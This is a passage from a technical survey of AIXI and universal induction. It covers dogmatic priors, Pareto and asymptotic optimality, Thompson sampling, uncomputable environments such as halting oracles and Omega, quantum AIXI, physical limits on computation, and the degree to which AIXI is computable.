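The construction adds one environment, ν, to the ordinary mixture ξ. While the agent follows the policy, ν produces exactly the percepts that ξ would. After the first deviation, ν pays nothing for ever. The new mixture is

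$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it is a legitimate universal mixture.

If ε = 0.01, the weights of ν and ξ are in the ratio 100 to 1, so AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to being ruined if it presses right. Pressing right earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is below 0.01. The value of pressing left is its expected reward under ξ, which in world B is close to 0.5 after a long run of rewards of 0.5. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left forever, although the right button would give twice the reward and do no harm.

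More experience doesn't help, because ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent presses left, so their relative weights don't change. Only pressing right could show that the threat is empty. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly, so its errors concern only actions it never takes.

A machine with such a prior need not look strange. With ε = 0.01, the new machine can simulate the original with a prefix of about seven bits, and if the enforced policy is simple, the original can simulate the new machine with a fairly short program. Such a short prefix would add correspondingly little to a predictor's loss, but AIXI can lose half of its possible reward for the rest of its life.

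A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at other tasks too. If AIXI earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximises only the next reward, because threats about later steps then have no effect on it. Bayesian agents also do well in ergodic Markov decision processes, provided that they look further ahead over time. In these environments, the current observation contains everything relevant and the agent can always return to an earlier state, so no mistake is permanent.

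The construction treats the mixture ξ as one of the possible environments, but the same effect can occur in a class that does not contain its own mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives each environment a double that behaves identically while the agent follows the prescribed policy and gives no reward after the agent deviates. Giving the doubles much more weight than the originals produces the effect.

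Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for agents that live for exactly m steps. Its machine requires every program to begin with an m-bit key, and combines the key with the agent's actions before passing the result to the rest of the program. Averaged over all keys, the percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, so every policy is equally good and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and we would have to redesign it for an agent that lives longer.

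### Scoring near the minimum

These priors make the intelligence score depend on the machine as well. Leike and Hutter take a computable policy that scores close to the minimum on one machine's measure and turn it into the dogma of an AIXI built on another machine. For a small enough ε, this AIXI follows the policy for as long as the discounted rewards make any real difference, so it also scores close to the minimum. (The minimum is slightly above zero, since some worlds pay whatever the agent does.)

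One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure by giving nearly all the weight to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. In the same way, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some universal machine.

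Even on a fixed measure, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI. Discounting gives distant rewards very little weight, so an agent need only copy AIXI's actions for the first k steps and can do anything after that. If each step's weight is 0.9 times the one before, a table covering 44 steps comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score. With only two possible percepts per step, the table would need about 17.6 trillion entries. It is a computable policy because it is finite, but knowing that it exists doesn't tell us how to find its entries.

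Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that a machine with a built-in threat is an unnatural choice, and they hope their results will help in the search for a natural one. That search has not gone well. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Requiring a short translation to and from a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter's results show that bad priors exist and that the definition of AIXI doesn't exclude them, but not that an ordinary programming language would produce one. They conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but that it is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the machine.

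### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He called this a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and it sounds like a modest but real achievement.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose that another policy does at least as well as policy π in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies act differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption.

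The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π is not. The class of all computable environments therefore contains, for every policy and every challenger, an environment where the policy outperforms the challenger. This makes an agent that always presses left as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Hutter's stronger notion, balanced Pareto optimality, requires the highest weighted total value over all environments. This is equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score, so it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

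### Learning to act optimally in the long run

A better test might be to ask whether the agent eventually acts as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy satisfies

$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\longrightarrow0$$

in every environment μ of the class, where hₜ is the agent's own history up to step t and V* is the value of the best policy from there. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy only needs the average of this gap over time to go to zero. It may go on making bad mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

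Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and according to Lattimore and Hutter the proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so the failure does not depend on a specially chosen machine. AIXI fails because it eventually stops exploring. If the right button has given no reward each time AIXI has tried it, programs in which it starts giving reward later still fit the history, but they need extra bits to specify when. Their combined weight, multiplied by the discounted gain from finding out, can fall below the reward AIXI expects to lose by testing the button again. AIXI then never presses it again, so it will not notice if the button does start giving reward.

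No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter's proof begins with world A, where pressing left gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing right gives 0. In this world, a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must, after some time T, stop making runs of right presses that cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight. If it kept making them, its value at the start of each run would be at most three quarters of the optimal value of 0.5, so it would never converge to the optimum.

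Another world is identical to world A until T, but such a run after T unlocks a reward of 1 for each further press of the right button. The policy never makes the run, so its observations and rewards are the same as in world A, and it never earns more than 0.5. Pressing right every time would have been worth at least 0.75, so the policy stays at least 0.25 short of the best value forever. The theorem holds for any computable discount function.

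Some agents can achieve the weak version, but no deterministic computable agent can. For any such agent, we can construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action its policy takes and 1 for any other action, much as Putnam did in his argument against computable predictors. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complex as the policy, and that natural environments don't generally seem to be adversarial in this way.

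Whether an agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal also depends on the discount function. Lattimore and Hutter show that no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). With these weights the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, and it may discover the better button only after a run of tests as long as its life so far. Testing that thoroughly and repeatedly would take up too large a share of its time. Legg and Hutter had found almost the same weights, 1/k², appealing because people also plan further ahead as they get older.

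### Adding exploration

If AIXI explores too little, an obvious fix is to make it explore more. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history. At step t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. In the first million steps, it starts around 14 bursts and spends about a hundred steps on them. The bursts keep getting longer, so the agent eventually tries every sequence of actions short enough to matter under its discounting. No computer can run this agent either, because finding the first environment that fits is uncomputable.

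Lattimore later defined BayesExp, which adds exploration phases to a Bayesian agent, during which it chooses actions for the information it expects to gain. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of reference machine, provided its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler idea that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs. It acts as if this environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of the discount weight, and then draws again. In the two-button example, it has a 0.2 probability of drawing world B and trying the right button, however few steps are left.

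This also deals with the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the agent draws the threatening environment about 99 times in 100. The other draws are ordinary environments, and the right button is better in some of them, so the agent eventually presses it and learns that the threat was false. AIXI averages over all the environments before it acts, so a small probability that the right button is safe never changes its decision.

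Leike and colleagues prove that in every environment of the class, the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the optimal value goes to zero. The result holds for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight, but it gives no rate of convergence. The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it can keep sampling wrong environments, though ever more rarely, and must follow the optimal policy for each one for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents Thompson sampling as a way to alleviate AIXI's failures.

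*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a more recent agent that predicts the total reward that follows each action instead of modelling the whole world. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but takes a random one with a small fixed probability. It aims at a looser form of strong optimality, in which the gap only has to end up below some ε. By Lattimore and Hutter's argument, no deterministic policy can achieve even this when ε is less than 1/4.

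### What exploration costs

Extra exploration can lose a lot of reward in the short run. Leike and colleagues describe a row of 1,001 levers. The first always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.999. One of the others gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. With ordinary discounting, a Bayesian agent pulls the first lever for ever and loses 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayesian agent loses about 1 unit of reward and Thompson sampling about 500. A repaired agent cannot have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI on AIXI's own machine, because AIXI already has the maximum, but it does gain a guarantee about the distant future, which has little weight in the score.

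Some mistakes are also permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well, eventually, as the best policy from wherever it has ended up. An agent caught in a trap can therefore count as optimal, because even the best policy from there does just as badly. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain large rewards. According to Leike and Hutter, BayesExp must even take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

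To get a stronger guarantee, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent that has acted badly can switch to the best policy and still get back most of the value. Thompson sampling's average loss of reward per step then goes to zero. The guarantee also requires a suitable discount function. With geometric discounting, the agent's planning horizon never grows, so recovery has to become faster and faster, and many simple environments fail the condition even though they offer a way back from every mistake. Discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t avoid this problem because the horizon then grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age.

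Without such an assumption, no agent can do well in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, pressing the left button first gives a reward of 1 at every step, and pressing the right button first gives nothing. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which world it is in, and nothing it does later can change its rewards.

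## A world that no program can simulate: the Church–Turing thesis as an assumption

AIXI's guarantees cover every environment that a program can generate, so whether they cover the real world depends on physics. The name "Church–Turing thesis" covers several different claims, though people often cite the thesis to settle the question.

### Three theses

The original thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states it as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A computation is effective if someone could do it with pencil and paper by following a finite number of exact instructions, without any insight. This idea is informal, so nobody can prove the thesis, but the exact definitions that Church, Gödel and Turing proposed in the 1930s all describe the same functions.

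The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a program can simulate every physical process to any desired precision. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. For processes that involve chance, the program only has to compute the probabilities, such as ½ for each result of a coin toss.

The extended thesis adds that if a realistic machine solves a problem in n steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most some fixed power of n steps. Most researchers expect quantum computers to violate this thesis. The obvious way to simulate 50 quantum bits on an ordinary computer is to store 2⁵⁰ numbers, about 10¹⁵, and each further quantum bit doubles the total. Quantum computers do not contradict the physical thesis, however, because the slow simulation still calculates the right probabilities.

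AIXI has no time limit, so the extended thesis makes no difference to it. The original thesis supports the regret bound for Solomonoff's predictor M. If people can only predict by computable methods, then M predicts nearly as well as any person, even on data that no program could generate.

The stronger results, M's convergence to the true probabilities and AIXI's maximal average reward, cover only computable sources and environments, so extending them to everything physically possible requires the physical Church–Turing thesis. *From AGI to ASI* states this thesis as an assumption. If a Turing machine can simulate every process that finite resources can realise, AIXI's class of environments includes every physically possible one. The paper calls the assumption widely accepted but not undisputed. Without it, M still has its regret bound, but AIXI has no comparable bound.

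### A box that answers halting questions

Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined a world where the physical thesis is false. Aliens tell us that some laws of nature are uncomputable, and offer to sell black boxes that answer one halting question per hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses Solomonoff's prior, which gives zero probability to such a box. The AI therefore concludes that the sample got every answer right by chance, and blocks the sale.

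M would not treat the answers as lucky guesses. Suppose we number all programs and ask the box about the first million in order. The answers form a string of a million bits, with 1 for a program that stops and 0 for one that runs forever. We can compute the whole string from the number of programs that stop. If five of eight programs stop, for example, we can run all eight side by side until five have stopped, and then we know the other three never will. The same procedure works for a million programs, and the count takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

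Nobody has to tell M the count, because its mixture contains a program for every possible count. A program whose count is too high waits forever and prints nothing. If the count is too low, the program stops waiting too early, and it drops out when the box reports that one of the programs it had given up on does stop. The program with the right count has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰ times a constant. By the regret bound, M therefore loses at most about 20 bits, plus a constant, on the first million answers, where a fair-coin predictor would lose a million. On a billion answers, M loses at most about 30 bits plus a constant. (At one question per hour, even the first million would take 114 years.)

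This calculation uses Barzdins's lemma, from 1968. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves that about log₂ n bits are enough to answer n halting questions, and that some lists of questions need that many. According to Kummer (1996), in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, a program that must print exactly n answers and then stop may need about 2 log₂ n bits, because it must also contain n. M's programs can continue past the end of the data, so they only need a rounded-up value of n.

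The short program needs unlimited running time, because the wait for the last program to stop grows faster than any computable function. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) gives the other half of Barzdins's lemma, which covers programs with a time limit. There is a list of halting questions for which, whatever computable time limit we set, a program that prints the first n answers within it must have at least cn bits, where c is a positive constant that depends on the limit.

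This means that no predictor we can run forecasts these answers well. If a computable predictor had a small loss on them, we could use its probabilities to compress the answers into a short program that also finished within a computable time. Every computable predictor must therefore lose at least some fixed fraction of a bit per answer on average. M can predict the box only because M is uncomputable.

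### Chaitin's Omega

Now suppose that the box prints the binary digits of Omega instead. This is Gregory Chaitin's name for the probability that a universal machine stops on a program supplied by coin tosses:

$$\Omega=\sum_{p\text{ halts}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The first n binary digits of Omega are enough to determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. The procedure is to run all programs side by side, adding each program's contribution to Omega when it halts, until the total exceeds the number formed by the n digits. Less than 2⁻ⁿ then remains to be added. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running will never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ. The survey *Randomness* gives the example of 10,000 digits, which are enough to decide halting for all programs shorter than 10,000 bits. The time this procedure takes grows faster than any computable function of the number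 of digits.

With the first n digits, we could find every string that programs of up to n bits print, and then print the first string missing from the list. That string has a complexity above n, so no program much shorter than n bits can print the digits.

M does no better than chance on a sequence like this. Gács shows that its total loss stays within a constant of the loss from giving every digit a probability of ½, so M loses about a million bits on the first million digits. This bound on the total loss doesn't show that M's probability for each digit converges to ½. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) prove in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that some universal predictors fail to converge to the right probabilities on some random sequences.

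Omega and the full list of halting answers contain the same information, since a machine with access to either could compute the other, but Omega is much more compact. The first 20 digits of Omega determine roughly the first million answers from the halting box, and M loses around 20 bits when predicting either sequence, up to a constant.

M can also use one uncomputable source to predict another. If a second box repeats the digits of Omega an hour after the first, M will soon predict the second box almost perfectly, because a short program can copy the digits from the first.

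### Whether the predictor can believe in the box

Dai's objection is about belief, so the calculation with 20 bits does not answer it. M gives positive probability to every finite list of correct answers, but zero probability to the box being right forever. This is because M gives positive probability to an infinite sequence only if some program prints it, and no program can print the complete list of correct answers.

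This affects finite predictions too. If M's loss grows at the same rate as log₂ n, each doubling of the record adds about one bit to that loss. After a million correct answers, M would give only about even odds that the next million are all correct, and after a billion, about even odds on the next billion. Most people who had watched the box answer a billion questions correctly would be more confident.

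It is unclear how strong the evidence for such a box could be. Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asked how well anyone could test one and raised the possibility that P = NP, with an efficient algorithm for all NP problems (those whose solutions are easy to check). An ordinary computer running this algorithm could quickly find any proof short enough for us to check, so it might pass every test we could set. We can confirm a "yes" from the box by waiting for the program to stop, if it stops soon enough. Confirming a "no" requires a proof that the program never stops, and some programs that run forever have no such proof in our axioms. Any finite record of answers could also come from a computable box that stores those answers.

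Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reply in the discussion of Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He argued that using the universal prior does not require assuming a computable universe, because the prior is only meant to beat any computable probability distribution over the universe. If a person's reasoning about an uncomputable box is itself computable, M's mixture already contains that reasoning. Someone who predicts well by trusting the box can therefore beat M by only a limited number of bits.

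But if people can connect the box to their computers, their methods are no longer computable. One could also give M access to the box by putting its answers on the extra tape that Ebtekar and colleagues use for background information. Dai had already pointed out that the same problem would then recur with a more powerful box. A prior built on machines with a halting box gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those machines.

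Dai had tried to avoid the whole series by measuring complexity with descriptions in the language of set theory instead of programs. This fails for a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true, because Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that the language cannot define which of its own statements are true.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later post by Dai, extends the argument to every probability distribution P. For any P, there is a smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below some extremely small threshold. This description of the number is short, so Dai thinks that a true formalisation of Occam's razor should give the number a higher probability than P does. Some commenters objected that the description does not let anyone compute the number, so it is no reason to give the number a high probability. Dai replied by asking how we can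 be sure that uncomputable physics would not let someone build a device that finds the number.

The same post asks whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff's predictor might do as well as any other agent we could build, even if its beliefs are wrong. For prediction, the regret bound gives a good answer for M itself, but not for its approximations. Choosing actions is harder because an agent that undervalues the box may never buy it, and so never see the answers that would change its estimate.

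### Physics beyond Turing machines

Nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine cannot, but several people have proposed one. The physicist Roger Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He argues that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, and so can do something no program can. To explain how, he suggests that consciousness depends on new, uncomputable physics, perhaps connected with the collapse of the wave function, in which a quantum measurement yields one definite result.

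Critics reply that we know the statement is true only if we know that the axioms are consistent. A program can prove that the statement follows from the axioms' consistency, just as a mathematician can. To outdo every program, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and Penrose has not shown that they do. The biology is doubtful too. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed that the quantum effects occur in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, but Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions there would last no longer than about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve cells take around a thousandth of a second to fire.

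General relativity may permit another kind of halting box. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a traveller can reach, in a finite time, a point that can receive signals from the entire infinite future of a computer left behind. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. A traveller who reaches this point without receiving a signal knows that the program runs forever. The equations for an ideal rotating black hole allow such points inside it, and in 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using these points for computation.

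The computer would have to keep working forever, with unlimited energy and memory, and the black hole would have to last as long. Within a finite time, the traveller would also be hit by all the light that ever falls into the black hole, with its energy increasing without limit. Many physicists expect this radiation to destroy the region that contains the special points, so real black holes probably do not have them.

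A less exotic possibility is that nature contains uncomputable quantities. If a particle's position is a real number with infinitely many digits, those digits could be the digits of Omega. But we can measure only a limited number of them before noise hides the rest. Wolfram's 1985 version of the physical thesis is conditional on this kind of limit. He assumed that physical systems hold a finite density of information and transmit it at a finite rate.

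### Quantum AIXI

In *Quantum AIXI*, Perrier (2025) asks what should replace AIXI in a quantum world, partly because simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers takes exponential resources. In this theory, QAIXI, both the agent and its environment are quantum systems. An action may be an operation that preserves superpositions or a measurement. A measurement gives the agent an ordinary observation and also changes the environment, so later observations depend on what the agent has chosen to measure.

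The prior has the same form as before. Each environment Q has weight $2^{-K_Q(Q)}$, where $K_Q(Q)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal quantum computer approximate Q to within a fixed error. The mixture after actions $a_1\ldots a_m$ is

$$\Xi_Q(a_{1:m})=\sum_{Q}2^{-K_Q(Q)}\,\rho^{Q}(a_{1:m}).$$

Here $\rho^{Q}$ is a density operator, a matrix that gives the probability of each result of any measurement the agent could make next. If all the measurements are compatible, meaning their order makes no difference, QAIXI reduces to AIXI.

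Learning is harder than in the classical theory. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so each measurement uses up some of the evidence, and the agent cannot go back and measure the same state in another way. By the Kochen–Specker theorem, the agent also cannot always assume that every measurement has a predetermined result that does not depend on which other measurements are made with it. Perrier states a convergence theorem in which the expected error after t steps is at most a constant divided by t, but only sketches a proof and describes the question as open. The theorem also assumes that the environment's average behaviour is stable and that the agent's measurements reveal nearly everything about it. QAIXI remains uncomputable, and even the state of the environment after a single step may be hard to calculate.

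Perrier argues that only the quantum mixture gives weight to local environments that violate Bell's inequality. This inequality limits how strongly distant measurements can agree if each result depends only on local conditions, and quantum systems can exceed the limit. But AIXI's environments do not have to be local. A single program receives all the agent's actions and, given enough time, can calculate the quantum probabilities of what the agent observes.

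QAIXI's programs are ordinary bit strings, so a fixed simulator should turn each of them into an environment for AIXI. The quantum prior would then save at most a constant number of bits when predicting what the agent observes. An agent with limited time could gain much more from quantum hardware, but Perrier leaves open when QAIXI would have an advantage.

### Limits on any computer

Even if the physical thesis is true, physics limits how closely a real computer can approach these ideal agents. *From AGI to ASI* lists three such limits among the constraints on superintelligence. The figures below follow from the standard formulas. In these, k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, m the mass, c the speed of light, h Planck's constant, ħ = h/2π, R the radius and E the total energy, including mc².

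| Limit | Formula | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: least energy needed to erase one bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann: most bits processed per second | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |
| Bekenstein: most bits stored in a region | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴² for one kilogram within a radius of 10 cm |

These numbers are enormous, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. At Bremermann's limit, a one-kilogram computer could process about 4 × 10⁵⁷ bits in a year, enough for one operation on each 191-bit program. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for ten billion years, could do the same for programs of 307 bits, the length of about 38 characters of plain text. A later bound, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, allows four times as many operations per second, which adds two bits. Quantum search needs only about the square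 root of the usual number of steps, so it could roughly double the length, but many useful programs are far longer than that.

Landauer's principle gives a similar figure. The Sun's energy output for a year would be enough to erase one bit at room temperature for each 181-bit program. A colder computer would use less energy per erasure. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle avoid most erasures, but Bremermann's limit would still apply to it.

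Memory runs out quickly too. Suppose an agent receives one of two possible percepts at each step and chooses between two actions using a table that stores one bit for every possible history. Under the Bekenstein bound, a one-kilogram memory with a radius of 10 cm could hold this table for only about 140 steps.

The Bekenstein bound also applies to Dai's halting box. A box of the same size and mass could not hold a question longer than about 10⁴² bits. Only finitely many questions would fit, and some program prints the correct answers to all of them, so a world containing this box could still be computable. The program would have to be about as long as the longest question, because it would contain the equivalent of that many digits of Omega.

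## Nearly optimal AIXI: how far from computable the ideal agent is

No computer can run AIXI, but one might still be able to approximate it. Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable, meaning that some program's guesses about what to do eventually settle on the right action, because a model that nobody can approximate would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI as Hutter first defined it is not always limit computable, but an agent that only has to be nearly optimal, and that uses a different definition of value, is limit computable.

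AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, an environment could compute AIXI's policy and give reward 0 while the agent follows it and reward 1 at every step after the agent deviates. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its policy. But the environment would keep at least its original weight, because its predictions would all be correct, so AIXI would eventually expect more reward from deviating. It would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

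### Estimates that rise and fall

AIXI's beliefs are a version of Solomonoff's M. A program can approach M(x) from below, because its estimate only grows as more programs finish printing x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is harder to compute, because it is the quotient M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the two estimates grow. For example, if the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) are 0.02 and 0.04, the prediction is 0.5. If the next program to finish has weight 0.01, the prediction falls to 0.4 if the program prints x followed by a 0, and rises to 0.6 if it prints x followed by a 1. The predictions still converge as both estimates approach their true values, so they are limit computable.

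No algorithm can approximate M's predictions from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof, which it credits to Sterkenburg. If such an algorithm existed, a program could use it to search for a continuation after which M gives a 1 a probability above ½, and could be certain it had found one as soon as the estimate passed ½. It could then add a 0 and search again. The search always succeeds, because after enough ones M gives another 1 a probability above ½. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should come to predict it almost perfectly, but this contradicts the fact that M gives infinitely many of its zeros a probability below ½.

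M's missing probability comes from programs that stop printing. Rescaling the probabilities at each step keeps the predictions limit computable, but removing those programs from the mixture may not. A program belongs in the reduced mixture only if it never stops printing. Deciding this is as hard as deciding whether a program stops on every input, which is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, build a universal machine for which the reduced mixture is not limit computable.

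### When two actions tie

To choose between two buttons, AIXI compares their expected rewards. Suppose a program produces estimates that converge to the true values. If these are 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right, the estimates will eventually stay on opposite sides of 0.55, and the program will rank left higher from then on. But suppose the successive estimates for left and right are 0.48 and 0.47, then 0.492 and 0.495, then 0.4991 and 0.4988. If the true values differ, one button will eventually stay ahead, but if they are equal, the lead may keep switching for ever. Either button is then optimal, but the program can't establish from the estimates at any step that the values are equal.

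Leike and Hutter show how hard a tie can be with an environment that works roughly as follows. It shows the agent a program p and secretly draws a number i, which is 0 with probability ½, 1 with probability ¼, and so on. The right button pays 1 at every step. The left button pays the same if p stops on input i, and otherwise the environment never responds again. Left is exactly as good as right if p stops on every input, and worse if p fails on even one. An agent that presses left in a tie would therefore reveal whether p stops on every input. (Always pressing right is optimal here too, so the difficulty comes from the rule for ties. Swapping the buttons creates the same difficulty for an agent that favours right.)

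The problem goes away if the agent may take any action whose value is within a small ε of the best. With ε = 0.001, only inputs 0 to 9 matter in this example, because the probability of a larger number is 1/1,024, which is less than ε. A program can guess "right" at the start and change to "left" if p stops on all ten, so it changes its guess at most once.

In general, a program can do something similar by keeping its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by a fixed margin. Once all the estimates are close enough to their limits, it stops switching. The margin has to be smaller than ε because small losses add up over time. If each step's weight is 0.9 times the one before, losses of at most 0.001 per choice add up to at most 0.01. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero at any computable rate, so the agent's value converges to the optimal value.

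### Rewards in worlds that end

Hutter's original value for an infinite horizon creates a different difficulty. Write $\nu^{\pi}(e_{1:k})$ for the probability that policy π receives the percepts $e_1\ldots e_k$ in environment ν. The original, iterative value and the recursive value that Leike and Hutter prefer are

$$V_{\text{iter}}=\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu^{\pi}(e_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k r_k,\qquad V_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\nu^{\pi}(e_{1:k})\,\gamma_k r_k.$$

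The recursive value weights the reward at step k by the probability of reaching step k, whereas the iterative value weights it by the probability that the world is still producing percepts at step m, as m goes to infinity. If the world might end, the iterative value therefore excludes any rewards received before it does.

Suppose that pressing left gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while pressing right gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues for ever without further reward. An agent that maximises iterative value presses right, even though left gives a hundred times as much reward, because the iterative value of left is zero. The iterative and recursive definitions agree in worlds that certainly continue for ever, but they can differ for AIXI, whose mixture includes programs that stop. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call the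 recursive definition "arguably the correct one" and restate all their results in terms of it.

The iterative value is also harder to compute than the recursive value. Suppose another environment shows the agent a program p and lets it go left or right. Left gives a reward of ½ at every step. Right gives a reward of 1 at every step while the environment runs p on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the world ends at the first input on which p never halts. Under the iterative value, right is worth 1 if p halts on every input and 0 otherwise, so the agent must answer infinitely many halting questions. Under the recursive value, if each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the agent needs to answer only seven. Right is better than left if p halts on the first seven inputs, because seven rewards of 1 are worth 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52.

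Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only add to the recursive total, which means a program can approach it from below. To find the value after a given history, the program divides this total by the probability of that history, which it can also approach from below. The quotient is limit computable for the same reason that M's predictions are. The iterative value lacks this property because looking further ahead can also reveal that a world ends, which removes rewards already counted.

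### Upper and lower bounds

The table lists how many levels of halting oracle are enough to compute each quantity. One level corresponds to limit computability. An asterisk marks a lower bound that holds on a specially built reference machine.

| Quantity | Enough to compute it | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | one oracle; a program can also approach it from below | not computable |
| M's predictions | one oracle | no program can approach them only from below or only from above |
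| AIXI with iterative value, exact | three oracles | must settle whether programs stop on every input* |
| AIXI with iterative value, within ε | two oracles | must settle whether programs stop on every input* |
| AIXI with recursive value, exact | two oracles | must solve the halting problem* |
| AIXI with recursive value, within ε | one oracle | must solve the halting problem* |
| Best policy in a known computable world, exact | one oracle | none given |
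| Best policy in a known computable world, within ε | no oracle | none needed |

The rows for AIXI assume an infinite horizon, and those for a known world assume that the world never ends and that the discount function is computable. An algorithm can plan nearly optimally in such a known world by ignoring everything beyond the point where the remaining discount weight is negligible and computing the rest. AIXI's uncomputability therefore comes from its uncertainty about which program it faces.

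Two oracles are enough to compute exact AIXI with recursive value, but the lower bound does not rule out that one is enough. Leike and Hutter state in both papers that AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof for AIXI itself uses the iterative value and a special machine, and their argument about ties uses a specially constructed environment instead of AIXI's own mixture. The exact recursive agent may therefore still be limit computable, at least on some machines.

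Tolerating small errors also brings agents that explore more than AIXI closer to being computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* replaces the optimal policies in BayesExp with near-optimal ones whose errors shrink over time. For suitable discount functions, the resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Waiting without a signal

Leike and Hutter conclude that they have found the limit-computable perfect agent they were looking for. A program that approximates this agent will eventually settle on a nearly optimal choice, but an observer has no way to tell when it has done so.

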